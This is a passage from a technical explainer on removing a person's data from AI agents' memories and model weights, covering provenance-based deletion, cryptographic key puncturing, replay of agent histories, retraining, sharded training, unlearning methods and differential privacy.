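In the third step, the software picks the set of candidates with the highest total of wᵢ − λcᵢ, where wᵢ is the value of candidate i, cᵢ is the resources needed to rebuild it, and λ is how much weight the operator gives to those resources. The requirement that memories return together makes this a known graph theory problem, which the software can solve exactly.

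Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records of agents using software tools and on long tasks spanning many sessions. After deletions, it restored 22.4 per cent of the candidate memories in the first set and 5.1 per cent in the second. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only 24.6 and 5.5 per cent, so most derived memories were permanently lost, often because the software couldn't recompute them without the deleted record. When records were corrected instead of deleted, it restored 45.1 and 33.1 per cent, because the software had a replacement to work from. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, left roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the affected memories in use after a deletion.

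These results assume a complete graph. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the arrows, 17.7 per cent of the affected memories stayed in use. Removing 5 per cent left 61.8 per cent in use. Losing one arrow can cut off everything beyond it. This is a serious problem for the attributed rule, because even an estimate of influence that misses only one real parent in a hundred could leave far more than a hundredth of the descendants undeleted.

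The tests in the fourth step wouldn't catch Dana's influence either. They check that a rewritten summary has the right format and that the tasks relying on it still work, so a summary that leads the assistant to approve invoices in two seconds might pass. MemoRepair also controls only what the agent can use. The withdrawn text may remain on the disk and in backups until somebody removes it.

### Destroying the keys

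In November 2026, *Forget the Lineage* introduced LinEra, a system that deals with the disk and the backups. It encrypts every message and memory, and computes each memory's key from its parents' keys.

1. The store holds one secret, S, and gives every item a random tag, t. A function F turns the secret and the tag into a key. For a source record, the key is k = F(S, t).
2. For a derived memory with parents 1 to m, the key is k = HKDF(k₁ ‖ … ‖ kₘ ‖ F(S, t)). HKDF is a standard function for mixing inputs into a new key, and ‖ means joining them end to end. Anyone missing even one parent's key can't compute the result.
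3. To forget a source record, the store replaces S with a version that still produces every other key but can't produce that one. Cryptographers call this puncturing.
4. Without the key to Dana's message, nobody can compute the key to the note, and without the key to the note, nobody can compute the key to the general rule. The store doesn't have to find the note or the rule. It doesn't have to reach the backups either, because the copies there need the same lost keys.

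Puncturing works because F is built as a binary tree with the seed S at the top. A one-way function turns each seed into two more, and the tag determines whether to go left or right at each of 32 levels until the path reaches a key. To puncture one key, the store deletes the seeds along its path and keeps the ones that branch off it, at most 32 of them. Those are enough to compute every other key, and nobody can run the function backwards to recover the deleted seeds.

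The store can also puncture a derived memory without puncturing its source. If the assistant has written something false about Dana, the company can destroy that note and everything derived from it while keeping her messages. LinEra encrypts vectors in groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. After a deletion, the store rebuilds the group without the deleted vectors.

Encryption adds little to the running cost. In a test store of a million items, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds.

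The security proof covers an attacker who obtains all the files, including every old backup, and the current secret, S, but not one who finds an old S. A company that backs up S along with everything else would therefore defeat the scheme, and the researchers suggest keeping S in dedicated security hardware. The graph also stays readable, so an attacker can tell that a deleted item existed and how many memories came from it.

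### What the guarantee covers

Destroying a message's descendants is enough only if the message's influence can't travel outside the graph. The researchers prove that it can't under the sound rule, in what they call the context confinement lemma. A source record's closure is the record and all its descendants. The lemma states that the content of everything outside the closure depends only on the other source records, the model's weights and the randomness in its writing.

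The proof is by induction on the order in which the agent wrote its memories. A memory outside the closure has no parent inside it, since otherwise it would also be a descendant of s. The model therefore wrote that memory from material that didn't depend on s, so the memory doesn't depend on s either. Under the attributed rule, the proof fails at the first step, because the model may have seen s even though the graph has no arrow from s.

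The lemma leaves out three things that, as the researchers point out, no storage scheme can remove:

- what the model's weights already contain
- information that other source records repeat
- copies that someone took out of the system before the request

It also assumes that the source records are independent of one another, which they aren't in a conversation. LinEra would keep Omar's "Thanks, nice and short" because it is a source record with no parents, even though he was thanking the assistant for an answer that Dana's rule had shortened.

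The lemma leaves another gap that matters for values, because it covers only the content of the memories that remain, not memories that ought to be there. Suppose the assistant had an old note to ring suppliers about new bank details, and deleted it because Dana's preference seemed to contradict it. Destroying Dana's messages and all their descendants doesn't bring the old note back.

### Seventy-one secrets and a test on Mem0

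To test LinEra, the researchers inserted invented secrets into LoCoMo conversations, such as a door code and the name of a building manager. A language model wrote memories from the conversations, and the researchers then had the store delete the messages containing the secrets. Acting as an attacker with every file and the current keys, they searched readable records and raw disk contents for the exact secret, tried to identify it from vectors, and looked for derived memories that mentioned its topic.

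These are the results for the largest model they used, Qwen2.5-7B, when it summarised whole sessions:

| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| LinEra with the attributed rule | 13 |
| LinEra with the sound rule | 0 |

Giving each item its own key protects the deleted message but not what the model wrote from it. Exact secrets were readable in derived memories in 60 of the 67 cases. All 13 leaks under the attributed rule were milder, revealing the topic, such as the existence of a door code, but not the code itself. That difference matters much less for Dana's preference than for a door code, because the preference has no exact form to protect. A surviving memory about the topic could be enough to keep the assistant brisk.

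The zero is not very surprising, because the sound rule makes everything the model wrote while it could see a secret unreadable. The test mainly confirms that the software does what the proof requires. *AfterDeleteBench* also reached zero, by removing every summary that drew on a deleted record and rebuilding it from the remaining records. It calls this an idealised upper bound because its researchers had built the summaries themselves and knew exactly what went into each one.

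The trial on Mem0 is closer to real use. The researchers gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for memories about each secret and deleted the three matches. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files, because Mem0 copies the old text into a history database when it deletes a memory. The trial used version 2.2.1, which Mem0 still listed as its latest in late November 2026. *Agent Zero Memory* describes Mem0 as keeping no record of old text, which is incorrect for this version.

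Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* tells developers that deletion satisfies erasure requests under the GDPR "without touching the rest of your data". It recommends confirming the deletion by searching again or looking at the dashboard or logs. In the trial, a search for live memories would have found nothing wrong. The trial covered only the open-source version that developers run themselves, so Mem0's hosted service may behave differently.

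Like Mem0, Claude Managed Agents keeps old versions of memories. According to Anthropic, developers can still list a deleted memory's earlier versions until a retention period ends or they delete the whole store.

With LinEra attached, the attacker found no secrets in Mem0's files, but only 1 of the 11 memories survived. Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages each time it extracts facts, so under the sound rule nearly everything Mem0 wrote after a forgotten message was a descendant of that message. In a longer run with 60 messages, ordinary deletion removed 20 memories and left six secrets in the history database. LinEra left no secrets but kept only 3 of 130 memories.

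### The cost of a large fan-in

The loss follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose people delete a random share p of all messages. Each message survives with probability 1 − p. Under the sound rule, a derived memory survives only if every one of the f source records behind it does, so its chance of survival is:

(1 − p)^f

If people delete 1 per cent of messages, a memory with a fan-in of 4 survives with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent, so the agent loses about 4 per cent of such memories. With a fan-in of 100, the probability falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the agent loses about 63 per cent. A memory with a fan-in of 69 is about as likely to be deleted as to survive.

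The measurements are close to the formula's predictions. When the 7B model wrote facts from four messages at a time, the mean fan-in was 3.8, and deleting 1 per cent of messages destroyed 3.8 per cent of derived memories. When the same model summarised whole sessions, the mean fan-in was 181.5, and the same deletion destroyed 73.0 per cent. Putting 181.5 into the formula gives 84 per cent, which is too high because fan-in varies. Memories from early in a conversation have few records behind them and survive more often. Applying the formula to each memory's fan-in and averaging the results gives 77.2 per cent.

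Each session has only about 22 messages. The fan-in, or number of records a memory derives from, is much larger because the model also read three earlier memories before writing each new batch, and those memories were themselves derived from earlier records. In a run with a smaller model, deleting one message also deleted 58 derived memories on average.

The obvious remedy is to show the model less each time it writes. The researchers tried several window sizes with the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two conversations. The last column gives a score out of 100 for how many words the agent's answers shared with the correct ones before any deletion.

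| What the model saw when writing | Mean fan-in | Memories lost at 1% deletion | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 messages | 2.0 | 2.0% | 23.5 |
| 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.9% | 24.1 |
| 8 messages | 7.0 | 7.0% | 20.7 |
| 16 messages | 11.7 | 12.0% | 18.2 |
| A session and earlier memories | 126.2 | 64.4% | 12.9 |

Small windows gave better answers as well as smaller losses, and the 7B model showed the same pattern. This is probably because a model reading four messages has less to leave out. It also copies more. With small windows, the 7B model repeated 68 of the 71 secrets word for word, compared with 60 when it summarised sessions, so small windows without LinEra make leaks slightly worse.

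The other remedy is to rewrite the lost memories from the surviving records. After a 1 per cent deletion, the 7B model's score with session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the memories of 169 affected sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and raised the score to 27.9. With four-message windows, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7, and 57 short rewrites restored it. The new memories are derived only from surviving records, so the guarantee still holds.

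These scores measure how well an agent remembers facts, the kind of memory that small windows harm least. A model that reads four messages at a time and never sees its earlier notes can't detect that Dana has complained every week since March. It would write "Dana wants quick answers" repeatedly but would have no chance to merge those notes into a rule for the whole office. Small windows make deletion easier but prevent much of this consolidation. Deletion is harder for a job like Anthropic's, which consolidates a whole store at once, because under the sound rule everything it reads could count as a parent of everything it writes.

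### When one person's request deletes everyone's memories

The researchers suggest that a service with many users should keep a separate secret for each user. That doesn't help an office with a shared memory, where a note merged from several records becomes unreadable for everyone if the key to any one of those records is lost.

Suppose Dana wrote 5 per cent of the messages in her office, scattered evenly among everyone else's. Honouring her request would delete about 19 per cent of memories derived from 4 messages and more than 99 per cent of those derived from 100. Her colleagues, who wrote the other 95 per cent and had not asked for any deletion, would lose nearly everything the assistant had learned from them.

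Real messages tend to come in blocks from one person, so the loss with small windows would be lower than this. If Dana usually talked to the assistant alone, most four-message windows would contain only her messages or none of them, and the loss would be closer to 5 per cent. Blocks reduce the loss much less if the model also reads older memories, because one of Dana's notes can appear in anybody's session.

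Deletion removes the most if Dana's preference reaches the self-description file. The software loads that file into every session, so everything the assistant writes afterwards has it as a parent. Her request would then delete all memory written since the file changed. The company could leave the file out of the graph, but then Dana's influence could pass through it unrecorded, and the lemma would no longer apply.

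Deleting everything derived from a record also lets people do damage. A departing employee could use a deletion request to destroy what the assistant knows about a project or about the employee's own mistakes. Someone outside the company might do the same by sending a few emails and later asking for their deletion, if the assistant had read them while writing notes on other matters. The company could refuse to delete more than the law requires, and Article 17 gives Dana no right to have a note about delivery dates deleted. But the company would then have to judge which derived notes contain her personal data, and the rule was meant to avoid that judgement.

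A company might do better to keep each person's notes separate and combine them only when the assistant answers a question. Deleting Dana's notes would then leave Omar's intact. But the assistant would have to work out its general habits again for each answer, and any answer it stored would still derive from everyone's notes.

Otherwise the company has to rewrite what it destroys, which requires the original messages. A company that deletes everyone's raw messages after 90 days and keeps only the summaries would have little to rebuild from. One that keeps the messages for years, in case a colleague leaves and asks for erasure, has to store a great deal of personal data so that it can delete some of it properly. Even with every message available, the rewritten memory might contain Dana's rule again, because the sources would still include her colleagues' thanks for short answers.

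## Replaying the agent's history without the person

Deleting everything derived from Dana's messages removes what the assistant wrote under her influence, but it doesn't restore notes the assistant dropped because of her or produce what it would have written without her. Replay can do both. The operator restores the agent to its state before the data arrived, removes the data from the record of what happened next, and runs that record through the agent again. Retraining without someone's data is the equivalent for a model's weights.

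Yao and colleagues, whose twin agent defines exact deletion, also worked out when replay achieves it and what it costs.

### The agent as a series of steps

They model an agent as a process that moves from one state, R, to the next. At each step the agent takes in one input from outside, which may be a user's message, a stored memory or the result of using a tool:

R(t) = F(R(t − 1), o(t))

Here o(t) is the input at step t, and F stands for the model and the surrounding software working together. Suppose the session has T steps and the data to be forgotten, z, first arrives at step τ (the Greek letter tau). The twin starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, except that z is missing from the input at step τ:

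R⁻ᶻ(t) = F(R⁻ᶻ(t − 1), o⁻ᶻ(t))

Exact deletion then means turning the final state R(T) into R⁻ᶻ(T).

Two lemmas follow. The first is that R(t) = R⁻ᶻ(t) for every step before τ, because both agents began alike and had identical inputs until then. The operator has therefore already computed the twin's history before τ and can keep it.

The second lemma covers every step from τ onwards. Each step reads the whole state, so everything the agent produces after z arrives counts as affected, as it does under the sound rule. Nobody can certify any of it as unaffected without finer attribution.

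### Why replay costs T − τ + 1 steps

The operator can't rely on any stored state from step τ onwards to match the twin's, so it has to start from the state at τ − 1 and run F once for each remaining step, or T − τ + 1 times. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method limited to reading stored records and running the agent forward can do better in the worst case.

In a session of 100 steps, forgetting data that arrived at step 90 means replaying 100 − 90 + 1 = 11 steps, while forgetting data that arrived at step 5 means replaying 96. Starting over would take 100 steps in either case, so replay saves many steps if the data arrived recently and almost none if the agent learned it early on.

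The proof covers a single item, but Dana sent hundreds. The same reasoning works if τ is the step of her first message and the operator also removes her later messages during the replay.

Replay is exact only under three assumptions:

- The model's choices are deterministic, or the operator can reproduce the same randomness.
- Every input after step τ, with z removed, is what the twin would have received.
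- The agent has done nothing irreversible in the outside world since step τ.

### Selective replay

Yao and colleagues call their procedure provenance-guided selective replay. It has five stages:

1. The software uses the provenance graph to find where z came from and the step at which it first entered the session.
2. It picks the latest checkpoint before that step. A checkpoint only marks a position, so restoring it means cutting the cache off there and loading a matching snapshot of the agent's working environment.
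3. It goes through the later inputs in order, removing z and keeping the rest.
4. It reruns tools that only read information, or reuses their recorded results. It simulates tools with real consequences, so that no email goes out twice.
5. The model writes the affected replies, summaries and plans again.

The researchers tested this on 280 short sessions adapted from three existing test suites, using the model Llama-3.1-8B. In each session, the agent received a piece of information, such as a home address, and used it in an answer and often in a summary or plan. The session then continued for 12 turns. After the deletion, the agent got a new task, usually one that needed the information, such as booking an appointment near the user's home. The table shows the share of sessions in which the information appeared in the agent's answer, its instructions to a tool or a new memory.

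| What the operator did | Facts from memory | Identifiers from tools | Office, banking and travel tasks | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 36 |
| Deleted the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 36 |
| Told the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 55 |
| Removed the source text only | 84% | 94% | 39% | 200 |
| Removed the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36 |
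| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 133 |
| Full reset, replaying the whole session without the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record had no effect because the running session still held the address in its summary, plans and cache.

Removing everything derived from the source stopped the leaks, but the agent still behaved differently from the twin. The score for this difference depends on whether the two chose the same tool and how far their instructions to it diverged. It was 0.37 when the operator did nothing, 0.22 after removing the source and everything derived from it, and zero after replay. The remaining difference of 0.22 arose because the removal also deleted summaries and plans that the twin would have had in some form.

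A shortcut that needs less computation did worse than replaying the history. In a smaller comparison, the researchers removed only the target's words from the cache and left the rest. The information still leaked in 13 to 93 per cent of sessions, depending on the suite, because the model had computed the later part of the cache from text that included those words. The agent's actions also ended up further from the twin's than they were with no deletion.

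The ninefold saving over a full reset overstates replay's advantage. Model providers already reuse the unchanged beginning of a text, and a reset that did the same recomputed 202 tokens, about one and a half times as many as replay. Even that advantage depended on the test's design. Half of the later turns were unrelated to the target, and the software could identify them, which requires the finer attribution that the second lemma rules out. The sessions were also tiny. The full reset recomputed 1,235 tokens, or about two pages of text, while Dana's assistant has months of invoices.

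### One question or six

The task in the last suite never called for the information, so the 0 per cent for telling the agent to forget does not count as a success. Yao and colleagues took 30 sessions from each suite and tried six approaches on the same agent: an ordinary task, a direct question, a request to think aloud, a question about what it had been told to forget, a request to list what it knew, and the start of a sentence for it to complete.

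When the operator relied on an instruction to forget, at least one of the six approaches recovered the information in every session. Just asking the agent what it had been told to forget recovered it in 87 to 100 per cent of these sessions. Removing only the source text failed in 73 to 97 per cent of sessions. None of the six approaches recovered any of the information after selective replay or the full reset.

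The researchers also compared replay with the reset when the model chose its words with some randomness. With the same random numbers, the two produced identical text in all 450 samples. With different random numbers, none of the statistical tests detected a difference, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the two are equivalent.

All these leak counts look for particular strings, so they can miss a preference, which is why the researchers also ran their revoked-preference test.

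### Memory that comes apart in blocks

Replay takes a lot of computation partly because the numbers an ordinary language model caches for each word depend on all the words before it. Removing one passage therefore invalidates the cache for everything after it. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) introduces a model called SMem that avoids this by splitting text into blocks of 64 tokens and encoding each block separately. SMem uses the stored blocks when it generates text but never changes them.

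Deleting a block therefore leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded that block. This follows from the model's architecture, so it holds whatever the model has learned. The order of edits doesn't matter. In a test, 100 random sequences of additions and deletions that ended with the same blocks produced memories that were identical to the last bit.

To test whether deletion also changed the models' behaviour, Wang and Liu planted a short key and an answer in a long text, then asked for the answer. Across 40 combinations of model, text length and distance, the models answered correctly between 3 and 82 per cent of the time. After they deleted the block containing the answer, accuracy was at most 0.3 per cent in every combination. Deleting the block next to it instead changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

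A further experiment measured how much of an ability depends on memory in the first place. Small models learned to copy rare words from elsewhere in a text, and managed it about 60 per cent of the time. Of those 60 points:

- 23 came from the memory of other blocks, and deleting the relevant blocks removed them
- 18 came from the memory of the block the model was working on
- 19 remained when the model had no access to memory at all

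The last 19 points came from both the weights and the words directly in front of the model, so the weights contributed at most 19 points. An operator who deletes a block can't assume that doing so also removes an ability learned in training.

A bigger problem for an agent is that the guarantee takes the text in the other blocks as given. If Dana's assistant ran on SMem and wrote a summary while consulting her complaint, the summary would go into its own block and remain after the company deleted the block containing her complaint. Block-wise memory makes a passage easy to remove, but the operator still has to find everything the model wrote after reading it.

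Nobody can add this design to an existing model because it has to be there from the start of training. The largest version has about 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. At the sizes Wang and Liu compared, SMem predicted text 7 to 9 per cent worse than the best conventional model they trained. They state that exact deletion from this memory doesn't certify erasure under any law.

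### Months of history

To replay the assistant's history from March to November, Dana's company needs everyone's messages, every document the assistant read, every tool result and the order in which they all arrived.

Some software keeps such a record by design. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which writes every event to a permanent log and computes the agent's state from it. A developer can branch off at any point, so if they change something at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onwards have to be run again. ActiveGraph can also reuse a recorded reply whenever the model would receive exactly the same request.

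That could reduce the number of steps to replay for Dana well below T − τ + 1. The second lemma assumes that each step reads the whole state, which is reasonable within one conversation. But an office assistant has thousands of separate conversations and sees only a few retrieved memories in each. If a request in June contained nothing of Dana's and nothing derived from her messages, it would probably be the same in the replay, which could then reuse the old reply. Once her preference reaches the self-description file, the replay can't reuse later replies, because every later request contains that preference.

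ActiveGraph's storage grows with the run, and it can't yet compress an old log, so Nakajima notes that a run of a million events has to be replayed in full. The log also contains many copies of Dana's words, because it records each request to the model, including any memories in the request. Once the company has built the new history, it must destroy the old log, which would otherwise still contain her words.

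Running a separate replay for each request would soon become impractical in a large office. Because the GDPR allows a month to respond, a company could collect the requests and run one replay from the earliest affected step.

The model may have been retired by then. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 15 June 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4. Requests to a retired model fail, so a customer whose assistant ran on Opus 4 that March couldn't replay its spring history in November. Anthropic preserves the weights, but customers can't use them. A newer model could process the old inputs, but the company couldn't tell which differences came from Dana's absence and which from the change of model.

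The assumption about randomness also fails on most hosted models. Developers used to reduce randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, but this was never fully reliable, and Anthropic's latest interface rejects that setting. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that a hosted model can give different answers even at temperature zero, because rounding errors vary with how many requests the server handles together. A model running alone on a local machine with fixed random numbers did replay exactly.

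Shah also shows that rerunning an agent from an early step redraws every random choice after it, so the outcome can change even if that step was irrelevant. If the replayed assistant warns Omar about the invoice, the warning may be due to Dana's absence or to chance. The company would have to run the replay several times to find out, and then choose which assistant to keep.

Current products offer much less than this. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey provide any way to roll an agent back. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit restores only the state of one session. It doesn't change anything stored for the user or the whole application, so it would not remove a rule shared by an office.

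### Replies to an assistant that Dana had changed

Selective replay keeps everyone else's inputs as they were, which works for stored documents but not for Omar's replies to the assistant.

The replay could leave Omar worse off than the original history did. Suppose the replayed assistant tells him to ring the supplier. The next input is still what he wrote after the original advice: "Done, paid it. Thanks, nice and short." Omar has now apparently ignored a fraud warning and thanked the assistant for a short answer it didn't give. The assistant might note that he disregards warnings, which is false, or that he likes short answers, which brings back some of Dana's influence, recorded as his own preference.

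Computer scientists argued about such cases well before agents kept memories. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) requires roughly that deletion leave things as if the person had never sent the data. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this is too strict for any service where people see each other's contributions, because nobody else could ever learn of the person's presence, even before a deletion request.

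They propose comparing the service after deletion with a run in which everyone else sends the same messages as before and the person sends none. The service passes if the second run could plausibly have produced its state. The person's data must stop affecting the service "except insofar as that data has already affected other parties in the world", so if Bob copied Alice's posts on a public noticeboard, his copies may stay after Alice leaves.

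Replay comes close to this standard, which seems the right target for a company. A company that invented different messages for Omar would be creating false records about an employee. But the standard fits a noticeboard, which only displays Bob's copies, better than it fits an assistant that learns from them. If twenty colleagues adapted to terse answers and came to expect them, the replayed assistant could learn from their messages to be terse again and still meet the standard.

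One partial remedy is to replay only the inputs that aren't responses to the assistant, such as invoices, contracts and the first message of each conversation. The assistant would then lose its colleagues' corrections, feedback and thanks.

### Payments and emails

By November the assistant has also acted on Dana's rule. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A payment to a fraudster fails the third condition, as does an email a customer has read.

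They classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts, and when one of the two reviewed a sample of 148 with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were less reversible, so the draft may overstate how reversible the tools are.

Restoring things inside the company can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi found that returning a file to its earlier contents wiped out edits someone else had made since. Careless replay can repeat an action. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a restored agent that retries a bank transfer under a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a second payment. It also reports that none of 12 agent frameworks guarantees that an action happens only once. Simulating the tools, as Yao and colleagues do, prevents such repeats.

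Simulation leaves the assistant with a history that never happened. In the twin's history, Omar's invoice is on hold until somebody rings the supplier, but the company actually paid it in October. An assistant restored exactly to the twin's state might remind Omar to settle the invoice, or include the money in next month's budget. To make the assistant usable, the company would have to add a record of the payment, which the twin wouldn't have.

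## Removing a person's data from trained weights

Replay rebuilds an agent's memory, but every replayed step runs on the same model. If the provider trained that model on Dana's conversations, the rebuilt assistant has her influence in its weights from the start, and only the provider can remove it.

### How conversations and ratings reach the weights

Developers build a language model in stages, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it to behave as an assistant.

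In fine-tuning, a form of post-training, the developer continues training the model on chosen examples of good answers. For each example, the software measures how badly the model predicted the text, then shifts the weights slightly so that the model would predict it better. If the provider picks a conversation in which the assistant told Dana "Yes. Pay it.", the model becomes a little more likely to answer that way.

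The provider can't simply record that shift and subtract it later. Training is incremental, as the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out, so Dana's conversation also slightly changed what the model learned from every example after it.

Ratings take a longer route. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, set out the standard method. The model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model r, which gives every answer a score. It estimates the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b as:

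P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the assistant, π, to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point, π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

This process can turn a narrow majority into a strong habit. Suppose the reward model learns from 100 comparisons between a short answer and a full one. Dana made 30 of them and always chose the short answer. Her colleagues chose the short answer 30 times and the full one 40 times. With Dana's choices, the short answer leads 60 to 40, and the reward gap that best fits the data is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the assistant started out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, its best policy under the second formula is to give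 the short answer 98 per cent of the time. Without Dana's choices, the short answer trails 30 to 40, and the figure is 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a large provider has so many raters that one person would rarely change the majority. One person could easily do so at a company that trains a model on its own staff's ratings.

A developer can also leave the main weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In LoRA, the common design, the software replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter for it with an inner dimension of 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many, so a provider could store one for each user.

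### What companies say about deleted chats

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts, the company won't train future models on a chat that the user has deleted, but the data remain in training runs already under way and "in models that have been trained". The same applies if the user switches off the training setting, which is on by default according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. With the setting on, Anthropic may keep chats in its training pipelines for up to five years in de-identified form. It also keeps feedback, such as a thumbs-down, for five years.

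OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The opt-out covers new conversations, but if someone who has opted out rates an answer, for example by clicking thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

Google lets people choose whether their Gemini activity is used to improve its AI, including the models behind Gemini. In its March 2025 notice, Google described switching off activity as a way to stop it from using future conversations. All of these controls apply only to future training, so they don't remove a conversation from a model already trained on it.

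Business accounts follow different rules, so whether Dana's office conversations reach any weights depends largely on what her employer has agreed to. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* describes people's rights over training data as "limited" and acting on requests as complex. Anthropic says that it doesn't link personal data collected from public websites to particular people and so can't always find the data a request refers to. It may also decline a request for a lawful reason. It uses techniques that make Claude less likely to reproduce training data.

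### Retraining without the data

The surest method is to take the person's data out of the training set and train a new model, because the data then can't have affected its weights. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

The obvious problem with retraining is the amount of computation it takes. Training Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, took about 1.7 million GPU-hours, according to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). Meta would need about 2,400 GPUs running continuously to repeat that within the month the GDPR allows for a response. A provider could collect many requests and retrain once for all of them, but Bogen and colleagues point out that it might still have to retrain the same model many times.

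Retraining takes much less compute if the data entered late in training. If the provider used Dana's conversations only in post-training, it can return to a checkpoint from before that stage and repeat the training from there without them, just as replay starts from the step before the deleted message. This is a good reason to keep users' conversations out of pre-training.

The provider also has to find the data, and developers don't usually organise training examples by person. The conversations under Dana's account are easy to identify, but Omar may have pasted her emails into his own chats. Bogen and colleagues give the example of someone who wants their photographs removed from an image model's training set. The developer would have to decide whether the request covers family photographs and pictures where the person is only in the background.

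### Training in shards

In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make retraining cheaper, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It works like this:

1. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, or shards, ideally with all of one person's data in the same shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint before each slice.
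3. To answer a question, the software combines the models' answers, for example by a vote.
4. To delete someone's data, the developer retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the checkpoint before the affected slice.

If a developer trained a model at Llama 2's scale with the data split into 20 shards of 10 slices each, and GPU time rose in proportion to the amount of data, retraining one shard would take 85,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.7 million for the whole model. If Dana's data were in the shard's last slice, retraining would take 8,500 GPU-hours.

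The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If N people in randomly chosen shards ask for deletion at once, the expected share of shards to retrain is:

1 − (19/20)^N

With 14 requests, that is about half the shards. With 50, it is 92 per cent.

SISA suits models that sort things into categories, because votes for "fraud" or "not fraud" are easy to count. If twenty models each write Omar a different reply, the replies are harder to combine. Each model would also have learned from only a twentieth of the data, and running all twenty would multiply the computation needed for every answer. Bogen and colleagues add that developers have to build in such a method from the start and can't apply it to an existing model.

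### Changing the weights of a finished model

Most research on language models therefore tries to adjust the weights after training. Xu and colleagues give a general formula that covers many of these methods. In its simplest version, known as gradient ascent, training looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

J(θ) = −λ₁ × L(forget) + λ₂ × L(keep) + γ × Ω(θ, θ₀)

L is the model's average error in predicting a set of texts. The minus sign in the first term means that training makes the model worse at predicting Dana's conversations. The second term keeps it good at predicting a sample of everyone else's data. The optional third term penalises weights far from the original weights θ₀. The developer chooses λ₁, λ₂ and γ to balance these aims.

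The first term fits the counterfactual standard poorly. A model that had never seen Dana's conversations would predict them about as well as it predicts any other office chat. But prediction error has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep increasing it until the model predicts Dana's text unusually badly, and an observer can then tell that somebody tried to remove it. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method of this kind, GradDiff, suppressed the target text well but scored badly on privacy because the resulting model differed so much from one retrained without the data. Leaving privacy out of the score reversed the ranking in GradDiff's favour.

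Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that pushes less on each text as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Another method, RMU, steers the model's internal activity on the unwanted text towards a fixed random pattern. Developers can also train a model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that this changes what the model prefers to output without directly removing the weights associated with the fact. An attacker can also use the refusals to learn which questions the developer targeted.

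### Deleting one person's adapter

If Dana's conversations trained only her own adapter, the provider can delete that file with almost no effort. The main weights never changed, so the remaining weights are exactly those the twin would have.

The provider has to delete every copy of Dana's adapter. Xu and colleagues warn that an adapter that is merely out of use may be recoverable. The provider must also not have trained other models on answers the adapter helped produce. If the whole office shares an adapter, separating one person's data from it is as hard as separating it from a shared memory.

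Separate adapters prevent much of the harm. If only Dana's sessions load her adapter, it can't change the advice Omar gets, but it also can't pass on anything useful she taught the assistant.

### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. A training method A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible models:

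Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under this guarantee, adding Dana's data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the provider would have been almost as likely to get the same model without her data. With ε at 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, which guarantees very little. Training software typically achieves the bound by capping how far one person's data can move the weights at each step and adding random noise.

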